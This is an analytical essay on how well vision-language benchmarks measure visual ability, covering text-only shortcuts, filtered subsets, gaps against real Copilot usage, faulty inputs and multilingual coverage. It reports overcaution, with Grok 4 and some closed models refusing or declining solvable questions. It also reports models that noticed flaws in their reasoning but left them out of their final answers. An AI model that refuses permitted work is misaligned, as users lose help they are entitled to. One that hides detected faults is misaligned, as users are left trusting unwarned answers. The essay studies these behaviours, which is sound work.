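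A model can learn to answer a benchmark's questions without the images, even if it hasn't memorised the questions. The same team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% above radiologists on average. The underlying model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it probably hadn't memorised the questions and must have learned patterns in how they were written. This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of reading X-rays, but much weaker evidence about other models, which hadn't trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind.

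### Coincidence in the MMStar audit

MMStar has 1,500 four-option questions, already filtered to remove those that text-only models could answer. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three small models on it with and without images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the same number of models answered correctly with the image as without it.

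Ties can happen by coincidence, so this result doesn't show that images are unnecessary for a fifth of MMStar. With three models, a question can have only zero to three correct answers in each run, so some questions will tie even if the text-only answers are unrelated to them. To estimate how many, the team shuffled the text-only results among the questions 999 times and counted the ties each time. On average, 17.0% of questions tied. Only the remaining 3.2 points, about 48 questions, need another explanation.

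On 164 of the 303 questions, all three models were wrong both with and without the image, probably because the questions were too hard for them. All three were right without the image on only 26 questions, and these are the most likely to be answerable from the text alone.

The excess over coincidence was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points). There was none in coarse perception, the general recognition of what a picture shows. This fits the idea that background knowledge replaces the image in some subjects, though Degtiarev and colleagues say only a review of individual questions could confirm it.

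Refusals make the test less reliable. Without images, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, compared with 10.3% with images. Refusals don't count as correct, so a model that often refuses makes a benchmark look more dependent on its images than a model that always guesses does. Excluding gpt-5-nano raised the share of ties to 34.4% and the excess to 7.7 points.

The audit also found 134 questions on which every readable answer was the same wrong option, which may point to errors in the answer key. But when two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. Agreement on a wrong answer is therefore a good reason to check a question but not to delete it, which supports MMGist's use of human experts.

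### Diagrams

In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) looked for several kinds of shortcut in questions about diagrams. They collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, which most models have trained on, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write four-option questions about them. Some questions are about recognising something in the diagram, and others are about relations, background knowledge or reasoning. The team tested 15 open models, all now well behind the best models.

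One possible shortcut is remembering the picture. Chi and colleagues redrew each diagram as a plain graph of its facts, with names joined by labelled links. The models scored about 2 points higher on the original diagrams than on the cleaner graphs, which the team took as a sign of slight memorisation. But the models may have been worse at reading these graphs, since they scored highest when given the same facts as sentences.

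Models can also use knowledge of the topic as a shortcut. The models scored 80.6% on recognition, supposedly the easiest task, and 85.7% to 87.7% on the other three. Chi and colleagues infer that background knowledge helped with the harder tasks. That is plausible, but the recognition questions may not have been easier to begin with.

The paper's best evidence comes from replacing the diagram with a blank image. On recognition questions, where background knowledge should help least, the estimated effect of language cues is about 15%, apparently meaning percentage points above the 25% chance level. One question asked which colour represented the television channel ITV4 in a graph. Without seeing the graph, a large Llama model reasoned that ITV4 would have a colour distinct from the other channels and correctly chose teal.

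Such questions remained in the set even though the team had discarded every diagram with a question it judged answerable without the diagram. Four annotators checked 300 diagrams and disagreed on the same judgement. The share for which they thought every question needed the diagram ranged from 78.7% to 100%.

### The same picture with different questions

Singla and colleagues kept the pictures fixed and changed the questions, to separate the effects of the two. They took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks, including AI2D and ScienceQA, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions about each image. Some were based on the original question, and the hardest kind was based on the image alone.

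All eleven models did worse on the new questions. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on those based on the image alone, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues see this as a sign that the new questions are harder to answer using shortcuts in the text.

The paper's own text-only test indicates instead that most of the drop comes from the new questions being harder. Six open models scored 40–69% on the original questions with the images and only 5–9% without them. Shortcuts in the text could therefore account for no more than about 9 of the 25 to 40 points these models lost on the hardest new questions.

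The 5–9% is also surprisingly low next to MMGist's 66.7% on AI2D. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the models probably had to write their own answers. If so, much of the text-only accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks comes from seeing the options. The two tests also used different models, and smaller models store less factual knowledge.

### Sorting questions by the role of the image

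People can decide which questions need their images by reading the questions instead of inferring it from model scores. Croteau and Heffernan did this in *Seeing Is Solving* for 541 mathematics problems with images from an American curriculum for grades 6 to 8.

| Role of the image | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 376 (69.5%) | Find the shaded area between two squares, with the lengths marked only in the figure |
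| Useful | 122 (22.6%) | Find the surface area of a box whose three dimensions are in the text |
| Not required | 26 (4.8%) | Find the price of one bracelet at four for $1, beside a photograph of bracelets |
| Insufficient | 17 (3.1%) | Find the distance between two points that the figure doesn't show |

In the "useful" example, the text gives the box's dimensions as 3 units high, 2 wide and 5 long, so the surface area is 2 × (3×2 + 3×5 + 2×5) = 62 square units. A model could solve the problem without the drawing, but a pupil who finds it hard to imagine a box would probably still want the drawing.

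A second person independently labelled 153 of the problems and agreed with the first on 71.9%. Agreement rose to 88.2% when the only choice was between "required" and everything else. People can therefore judge fairly reliably whether a problem needs its image, but they often disagree about whether an unnecessary image is helpful.

Some problems need the image even though their text seems complete. One asks for the perimeter of a wire picture frame around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle. Without the figure, OpenAI's o3 added up the sides and answered 36. The figure shows that the wire runs around the rectangle in a row of semicircles, and the correct answer is 62.8.

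Croteau and Heffernan tested six models on the 376 problems that require an image, running each problem three times with the image and three times without it. Without the image, the models marked the problem as unsolvable in 95.4% to 98.9% of runs and answered correctly in at most 2.7%.

This is almost the opposite of what Asadi and colleagues saw, and the prompts probably explain much of the difference. Croteau and Heffernan told the models how to mark a problem as unsolvable and to list the missing information, and the answers were numbers or expressions rather than multiple-choice options. Their prompt also led some models to refuse when the figure was there, as Grok 4 did in 31.7% of its runs.

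### Whether a model looks at the image it has

A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. A text-only test can't show this because it removes the image. To find out, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes, as they can with the paired photographs in VQA v2.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much open models need the image on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a certain object is in a photograph. Randomly deleting 75% of the image's encoded form lowered the scores of two models by only about 3%. With no image at all, all seven models fell to about 50%, the chance level for yes-or-no questions. The models did use the images, but a small part of each was enough for most questions.

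They then hid the object in the photographs that do contain it. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original photographs, 90% when black covered the exact shape of the object, and 74% when a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings. A black shape in the outline of a baseball glove still looks like a glove, so the 90% is only weak evidence against the model. The 74% is stronger evidence, although a glove is a reasonable guess if the rest of the photograph shows a baseball game.

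The clearest case is when a different object replaces the one in question, so the correct answer becomes "no". Six models still answered "yes" for between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of these photographs. Often, the scene or the wording of the question seems to have influenced the answer more than the object did. The models tested are small or old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the strongest current models.

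### Scores and rankings after filtering

Yuan and colleagues tested 27 models on the full pool of 23,250 questions and again on the 7,262 that passed MMGist's filters. The average score fell by 20.3 points, from about 62% to 42%, but the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The top three models kept their places, and 21 of the 27 moved at most one place.

The saturation filter also removed nearly 5,000 questions that models had learned to answer with the image but couldn't reliably answer without it. Removing questions that models get right lowers any score, so the 20.3-point drop doesn't measure how much questions answerable without the image had inflated the scores. The drop was 32.6 points for the questions from MMMU and MMMU-Pro but only 8.6 points for visual puzzles, which few models could solve in the first place.

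Yuan and colleagues also report that MMGist separates models 78% better than the full pool, measured by the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by the average score. The standard deviation alone, calculated from the published scores, is about 20% higher, at 11.5 points on MMGist and 9.6 on the full pool. The rest of the improvement comes from MMGist's lower average score.

As on WorldBench, part of the high correlation comes from mixing strong and weak models, whose scores on the full pool ranged from 39.7% to 77.3%. But models with similar scores changed places, with GPT-5 dropping from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd.

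Asadi and colleagues found more change in the rankings of three strong models. Their cleaning method, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of each of the three benchmarks in the table above, and the second- and third-ranked models swapped places on two of them.

B-Clean is much less precise than MMGist's filter, because one lucky guess by any model is enough to remove a question. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right $1-0.8^3\approx 49\%$ of the time, so B-Clean could remove about half of a benchmark in which every question needs its image. The remaining questions are those the models guessed wrong, and their text may be misleading. After cleaning, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA with the images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among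 five options.

Removing the questions that at least one of the three models could answer without the image reversed the ranking of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the full MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led by 8 points, 76.0% to 68.0%. On the 428 remaining questions, it trailed by 1.1 points.

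## Abilities the benchmarks leave unmeasured

Filters like MMGist's remove questions that models can answer without the image, so the remaining questions are a better test of vision. But a filter can't add questions about abilities that a benchmark never covered. The argument that such abilities exist, and that current scores are a poor guide to them, has three steps:

1. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the questions require that ability, sample it widely enough and reward it in the marking.
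2. For some abilities, benchmarks contain few or no questions like that.
3. Benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about those abilities, whether the scores are high or low.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, including models that take images. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of construct validity.

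A question may not require the ability it seems to test. In *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier models often answered "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana in a picture, because most bananas in their training data were yellow. If every banana in a benchmark is yellow, those answers count as correct.

The questions may also come from too narrow a range. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that uses easy numbers because pupils work without calculators. A good AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. At least 27.0% of the benchmarks in their review relied partly on whatever material was easiest to get. IconQA, ScienceQA and the STEM dataset arguably did the same, since most of their questions come from one publisher's existing exercises.

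Finally, the marking may ignore an ability. On most benchmarks, a model that admits it can't tell earns zero, the same as a model that answers wrongly, so guessing never costs anything. Suppose each wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points instead. A model that is right with probability $p$ would gain an average of $p-\lambda(1-p)$ by answering and nothing by declining, so answering would pay only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

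With a penalty of $\lambda=\tfrac13$ for each wrong answer, a blind guess among four options has an expected score of $\tfrac14-\tfrac13\times\tfrac34=0$, the same as declining. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty ($\lambda=0$), so even a blind guess is expected to score higher than declining, and a model gains nothing by knowing when to decline.

### What people ask models to do with images

To find out which abilities the benchmarks have no questions for, researchers need a list of abilities from another source, such as what people use the models for. *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026) studied 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which someone uploaded an image to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

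To protect privacy, the team worked from short summaries written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and never saw the images. They sorted the conversations into ten capabilities, such as recognition (identifying and describing what a picture shows), reading text, reasoning, drawing on knowledge, writing text and writing code. Each conversation has one main capability, and about 74% also have a second.

They then collected 253 benchmark papers and had AI models label the tasks in them with the same ten capabilities. After removing tasks without still images and 17 very broad tasks, they had 866. For each pair of capabilities $i$, they calculated a supply-to-demand ratio,

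$$\text{S/D}_i=\frac{b_i/866}{u_i/42{,}617},$$

where $b_i$ is the number of benchmark tasks that need both capabilities and $u_i$ is the number of conversations that use both. A ratio of 1 means that the pair is as common in benchmarks as in use.

Recognition with reasoning has 218 benchmark tasks and 3,437 conversations, for example about working out the impedance of a circuit from its diagram. Its ratio is

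$$\frac{218/866}{3{,}437/42{,}617}=\frac{25.2\%}{8.1\%}\approx 3.12,$$

so benchmarks test this pair about three times as often as people use it.

Knowledge with written output was the most common pair in the conversations, with 3,563, but it has only 16 benchmark tasks:

$$\frac{16/866}{3{,}563/42{,}617}=\frac{1.8\%}{8.4\%}\approx 0.22.$$

Users asked Copilot for work such as writing exam questions from a syllabus or filling in a mental health worksheet, while the benchmark tasks require only a short answer or explanation. A ratio of 1 would require about 72 tasks.

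The ten most common pairs account for just under half of the conversations.

| Pair of capabilities | Share of conversations | Benchmark tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and writing | 8.4% | 16 | 0.22 |
| Recognition and reasoning | 8.1% | 218 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 7.8% | 85 | 1.26 |
| Recognition and writing | 5.4% | 89 | 1.91 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 5.0% | 83 | 1.92 |
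| Code and recognition | 3.9% | 3 | 0.09 |
| Data analysis and recognition | 2.7% | 9 | 0.39 |
| Reading text and recognition | 2.3% | 40 | 2.00 |
| Reading text and writing | 2.1% | 8 | 0.43 |
| Code and reasoning | 2.0% | 2 | 0.11 |

Benchmarks favour tasks with a short, fixed answer. Even in recognition and writing, many benchmark tasks ask only for a caption. Benchmarks probably favour short answers partly because longer ones take more work to mark. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks use exact matching for at least some questions, which works for a label or a number but not for a report.

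The ratios would still be low even if a fair number of the labels were wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled the benchmark tasks, chose different sets of capabilities for 500 of the 864 tasks that both classed as using still images, and a third model settled the disagreements. Even so, mislabelling is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as 16 tasks instead of 72. A benchmark task can also have up to four labels and so count towards as many as six pairs, while a conversation counts towards only one, which tends to raise the ratios.

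The claim that generating code from images is almost untested needs qualifying. Ye and colleagues count three tasks that combine code with recognition, but they cite at least four benchmarks that test models on turning images into code. ChartX and Plot2Code test reconstructing charts, and Web2Code and Design2Code test building web pages. Counting all four would raise the ratio only to 0.12.

Many of these tasks may not really test vision. Two people read 200 of the conversations and judged that, on average, 30% could not reasonably have been completed from text alone, with a sampling error of about six points either way. In the other 70%, the image was probably a convenience, such as a screenshot of code that the user didn't want to retype. A text-only benchmark of writing or programming gives some evidence about those tasks, as long as the model reads the screenshot correctly. A low ratio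 therefore shows that benchmarks differ from everyday use, but not always that a visual ability is untested.

The conversations are also more than two years old and come from what Ye and colleagues call "an early adoption phase" of Copilot's image features. They exclude business and education accounts, whose users may have different needs. Ye and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on 23,413 ChatGPT conversations, but that data doesn't separate images people uploaded from those ChatGPT made. The ChatGPT data is better evidence for the list of ten capabilities than for their shares.

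### MMMU and Bloom's levels of thinking

Theories of learning also suggest abilities to look for. Abootorabi, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) based *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort learning goals into six levels of thinking. They divided the levels into 106 kinds of visual task and wrote 7,747 questions to cover them. They also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash sort 1,080 MMMU questions into the same categories.

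| Level | Example | Categories with an MMMU question | MMMU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recognise a flag | 25 of 39 | 77 (7.1%) |
| Understand | Interpret the emotion on a face | 12 of 21 | 134 (12.4%) |
| Apply | Use a scientific concept on what the picture shows | 3 of 7 | 47 (4.4%) |
| Analyze | Draw a conclusion from a chart | 13 of 19 | 717 (66.4%) |
| Evaluate | Judge whether a picture suits children | 4 of 9 | 5 (0.5%) |
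| Create | Write a dialogue or design an experiment | 4 of 11 | 6 (0.6%) |
| No match | | | 94 (8.7%) |

Two thirds of the MMMU questions fall under "analyze", and 45 of the 106 categories have no questions. The empty categories include resolving ambiguity, spotting toxic content and writing dialogue.

The 66.4% for "analyze" depends heavily on how Gemini 3 Flash classified mathematics. It put 344 questions under "math reasoning", which belongs to "analyze", but the taxonomy also has a category under "apply" for using a mathematical formula. If all 344 belonged there instead, "analyze" would fall to 34.5%. Abootorabi and colleagues describe no human check of these classifications, so the split between "apply" and "analyze" is uncertain. The near absence of "evaluate" and "create" is more certain, because only 11 questions fell into those levels and even a few dozen mistakes would leave them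 small.

Some of the 45 categories that are empty in the sample may contain questions in the full benchmark. A random sample of 1,080 questions would miss a category with 12 of MMMU's 11,550 questions about 30% of the time.

MMMU is an exam-based test of college knowledge, so it has no particular reason to include jokes or poems. These gaps matter when people treat it as a measure of general visual ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), published before most current vision-language models existed, argued that researchers treat a few influential benchmarks as stand-ins for general progress, which the benchmarks can't validly measure.

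BloomBench covers all six levels, but its "create" questions are multiple choice. A model may have to pick the best ending for a poem from four options, one of them designed to mislead. Abootorabi and colleagues call this discriminative creativity. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, got 86% of these questions right in English. This score is fairly good evidence that the model can recognise a suitable ending, but little evidence that it can write one.

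### Faulty images and questions without an answer

Almost every benchmark question has a correct answer and comes with the right image. Users sometimes upload the wrong picture, forget to attach it or ask about something it doesn't show. VLM@school includes some questions that can't be answered from the image, but most benchmarks for school and college subjects don't test whether a model can recognize such questions.

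*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice flawed questions. It takes questions from existing benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro and MathVista, and damages them in 12 ways. After two AI models and then human reviewers checked each one, 3,146 of about 12,000 remained. Fourteen models received these questions without any hint that something was wrong. One question asked about a part of the skull, but its image was a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 named a structure anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch.

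A model detects a fault only if it states openly that there is one. If it does, three AI judges also rate its diagnosis and its remedy from 0 to 2. The overall score is

$$\text{score}=\text{detection rate}\times\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{diagnosis}}{2}+\frac{\text{remedy}}{2}\right).$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 detected 31.7% of the faults and scored 1.79 for diagnosis and 1.95 for remedy, so its overall score was 29.6 out of 100. It handled the faults it detected very well, but it missed most of them.

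| Kind of fault | Inputs | What is wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | 584 | The question is ambiguous or its aim is unclear | 12.9 |
| Contradiction | 862 | The text and the images disagree with each other or within themselves | 21.0 |
| Missing information | 1,405 | The image or the question is absent, damaged or unrelated | 26.4 |
| Impossible question | 295 | Nobody could know the answer from the evidence | 65.4 |

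On average, the models detected 33.2% of the faults. The row for missing information combines 300 inputs without an image, 300 without a question, 300 with an unrelated image and 505 with a damaged image, so its average can't show how often models notice a missing image.

Li and colleagues also read the reasoning that five models wrote before answering. The reasoning mentioned the fault in 47% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 28%. An ordinary benchmark marks only the final answer, so it would miss both the models' ability to detect the fault and their failure to report it.

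Every input in MMPCBench is faulty, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model objects to sound inputs. A model that objected to everything would have a perfect detection rate. False alarms are a real risk, since Grok 4 refused solvable problems in Croteau and Heffernan's test.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, included answerable questions for this reason. Their benchmark, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, and half of the questions can't be answered from the photograph. In one test, they gave eleven models only the photograph and the question, as a user would. In the other, they asked the models whether the question could be answered.

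| Models | Declined unanswerable questions | Answered answerable questions | Called unanswerable questions unanswerable, when asked | Called answerable questions answerable, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open | 11.4% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| 3 closed | 16.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 68.4% |

When the models weren't explicitly asked whether a question was answerable, they answered almost everything. The open models correctly chose whether to answer or decline 55.7% of the time and the closed ones 57.2%, compared with 50% for always answering. Asking explicitly helped a great deal but also made the models too cautious, and the closed ones called nearly a third of the answerable questions unanswerable.

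The effect of asking supports the view that the prompts explain much of the difference between Asadi and colleagues' results and Croteau and Heffernan's. Judging that evidence is missing and acting on that judgement without being asked are separate abilities, and a test with an "unanswerable" option measures only the judgement.

VAD-R's questions also contain fewer clues to whether they are answerable than those in some older tests of whether models decline to answer. A small classifier that He and Chen trained to predict, from a question's wording and options alone, whether it was answerable was right 90.2% of the time on the older benchmark MM-UPD but only 48.2% on VAD-R, about the same as guessing. A model could therefore do well on MM-UPD by recognising how its unanswerable questions are written.

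AI models wrote and checked most of VAD-R. A manual check of 100 test questions found 93 correctly labelled, so a few "unanswerable" questions may have an answer, which could make the tested models look slightly worse than they are. Errors at that rate can't explain a figure as low as 11% or 16%.

### Languages other than English

The seven main benchmarks, from VQA to MMMU, are all in English. VLM@school, ruCLEVR and CMMMU test models in German, Russian and Chinese, but each has its own questions, so comparing their scores with English ones mixes the effect of language with the effects of subject, format and difficulty. BloomBench allows a better comparison between languages because it has every question in both English and Arabic.

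All eight models that Abootorabi and colleagues tested did worse in Arabic than in English, by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The gap was 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 5.5 for GPT-4o mini. It was only 2.2 for Gemma 4 31B, which scored 89.8% in English and 87.6% in Arabic. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the gap shrank from 6.7 points for the smallest to 2.4 for the largest. Most of these models are small, and the strongest current models may have an even smaller gap.

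The team also ran 908 of the questions in Spanish. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 87.2% in English, 84.9% in Spanish and 80.0% in Arabic. This fits the idea that models do worse in languages with less training data, though three languages are too few to establish a pattern. An AI model translated the questions, so some of the Arabic gap may come from awkward or wrong translations. The human and AI checks on a sample of 969 questions covered the translations and found 15 errors of any kind, which suggests translation problems had only a small effect.

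BloomBench tests little of a model's ability to read text in images. Abootorabi and colleagues looked for pictures with as little text as possible, so the benchmark's Arabic score mostly reflects how well a model understands a question in Arabic. It is a poor guide to whether the model can read an Arabic street sign, form or handwritten note. The researchers mention another Arabic benchmark, CAMEL-Bench, which does include handwritten documents.

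Translating an English benchmark also leaves knowledge of other cultures untested, because a translated question about American state capitals is still about America. PoVisLE avoids this problem for Polish by using questions about Poland. MMPCBench has only English and Chinese questions, so its results on faulty inputs may not hold in other languages.

### A grid of subjects, grades, images and formats

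*BenchBrowser* (2026) recommends looking for gaps by keeping the ability fixed, changing one feature at a time and checking whether any questions remain. This also works for the attributes of vision-language benchmarks. In the grid below, "many" means at least 5,000 questions, "few" means fewer than 5,000, and "none" means that the benchmarks named in the grid have no such questions. A finished product is, for example, a letter, a report or a working program.

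| Subject | Grades | Main images | Multiple choice | Short answer | Finished product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | None | Photographs | Many (VQA) | Many (VQA) | None |
| Plain solids | None | Rendered scenes | None | Many (CLEVR) | None |
| Mathematics | Pre-K–3 | Icon drawings | Many (IconQA) | Many (IconQA) | None |
| Natural science | 1–6 | Diagrams | Many (AI2D, STEM dataset) | None | None |
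| Mathematics and natural science | 7–12 | Diagrams and figures | Many (MDK12-Bench, K12Vista) | Many (K12Vista) | None |
| History, religion and social studies | 1–12 | Maps and paintings | Few (ScienceQA) | Few (VLM@school) | None |
| Art and music | 8–10 | Paintings and sheet music | None | Few (VLM@school) | None |
| Science, medicine and engineering | College | Mixed | Many (MMMU) | Few (MMMU) | None |
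| Humanities and art | College | Mixed | Few (MMMU) | Few at most (MMMU) | None |

The entry for K12Vista's short-answer questions is an estimate. The benchmark's 33,660 questions are spread fairly evenly over three formats, so each format has roughly 10,000 questions for middle and high school.

The questions are concentrated in mathematics and science, and most are multiple choice. The STEM dataset alone has about 860,000 mathematics questions, while VLM@school has 166 on music. Elementary science has many questions, but all are multiple choice, so the answer options could account for much of a high score there.

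The last column is empty in every row. ScienceQA comes closest to an exception because Lu and colleagues had people rate the explanations that models wrote, but those ratings are separate from the benchmark's score.

"Many" describes only the number of questions, and they can still be a narrow sample. IconQA's mathematics questions, for example, all come from IXL. The questions therefore deserve a closer look when a cell has many of them, but an empty cell is enough to rule out a claim based on these benchmarks.

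The grid would be much emptier if it had a separate row for each language. For example, none of its benchmarks has questions in Arabic.

### Whether specialised benchmarks fill the gaps

Hundreds of specialised benchmarks exist, so no single one has to cover everything. VAD-R tests declining, PoVisLE tests Polish, and VLABench tests whether a model can guide a robot. In their review of evaluation methods, Li and colleagues rate how well each type of benchmark covers five abilities. Benchmarks with still images get a low rating for following events over time, modelling the physical world and combining several kinds of input. Benchmarks for driving and robotics get high ratings for most of the same abilities. These ratings are the team's own judgements, but they support the view that other benchmarks cover some of what those with still images can't.

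This reply is strong against anyone who judges the field by MMMU alone, but weaker against the Copilot study, because Ye and colleagues pooled 253 benchmarks, many of them specialised, and these still rarely tested writing from knowledge.

Separate benchmarks also don't measure how well a model combines abilities. Suppose a model reads a photographed table correctly 95% of the time and writes correct code from a typed table 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will do both correctly $0.95\times0.90\approx 86\%$ of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a crowded table can be harder both to read and to write code for. Only a test of the whole task can measure the combined accuracy, and most of the Copilot conversations combined at least two capabilities.

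A benchmark also helps only if people use it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that companies releasing new models often report a single benchmark for social bias, the accuracy score of BBQ, although the study included several others. Model rankings on this score agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, so it may mostly measure reasoning. The study wasn't specific to vision, but the same could happen with declining or with languages.

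### Whether stable rankings make the gaps harmless

Removing about two thirds of the questions in MMGist's pool hardly changed the models' ranking. This might suggest that adding questions on new abilities would barely change it either, and that the existing scores are good enough for choosing a model.

MMGist shows that the ranking holds with fewer questions, but its smaller set came from the same 18 benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for new kinds of questions.

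The objection has some broader support. Desai and colleagues compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Model rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks meant to test different capabilities as between benchmarks meant to test the same one. A single general ability may explain most scores, in which case a model's score on one capability would be a fair guide to its score on another. Alternatively, the benchmarks may fail to separate the capabilities they name. Desai and colleagues favour neither explanation outright, though they suggest that the capabilities "may not discriminate that well".

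The agreement was much weaker among safety benchmarks, even those with the same stated aim. Noticing faults and declining to answer are closer to safety behaviour than to knowledge, and results on MMPCBench suggest that a model's ordinary ability predicts them poorly. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, detected 53.3% of the faults. Gemini 3 Pro detected 37.4% and GPT-5.2 detected 28.2%, although both are far larger and presumably score higher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model also did slightly better than the 27-billion-parameter one.

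Even a stable ranking doesn't show how good the models are. On VAD-R, the best of eleven models could be the right choice and still answer most of the questions it should decline. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model at all needs to know how often it fails.

### Whether rare abilities matter

Some of these abilities may not be worth testing. Ye and colleagues count only 481 conversations, about 1%, under spatial awareness, and few users of a general assistant will need a model to write an ending for a poem about a photograph. A benchmark based on everyday use would give such abilities little weight.

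The biggest gap in the Copilot study isn't rare, however, because writing from knowledge was the most common pair of all. Frequency is also only part of what matters. The expected harm from a failure is roughly

$$\text{how often the situation arises}\times\text{how often the model fails}\times\text{the cost of each failure}.$$

If 1% of uploads had the kinds of faults in MMPCBench and models missed two thirds of them, a service that handles a million uploads a day would give about 6,700 answers based on faulty inputs, with no warning to the user. Most would do little harm, but a confident answer about the wrong medical scan could be serious. Nobody knows how common such faults are, since the Copilot study didn't count them.

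A benchmark built only from records of past use would also miss abilities that people would want if models had them. People who find that a model can't read their handwriting or their language will probably stop asking it to, so those requests disappear from the data. The low share of spatial questions may have a similar cause, since a 2024 assistant was of little use for guiding a robot or judging distances.
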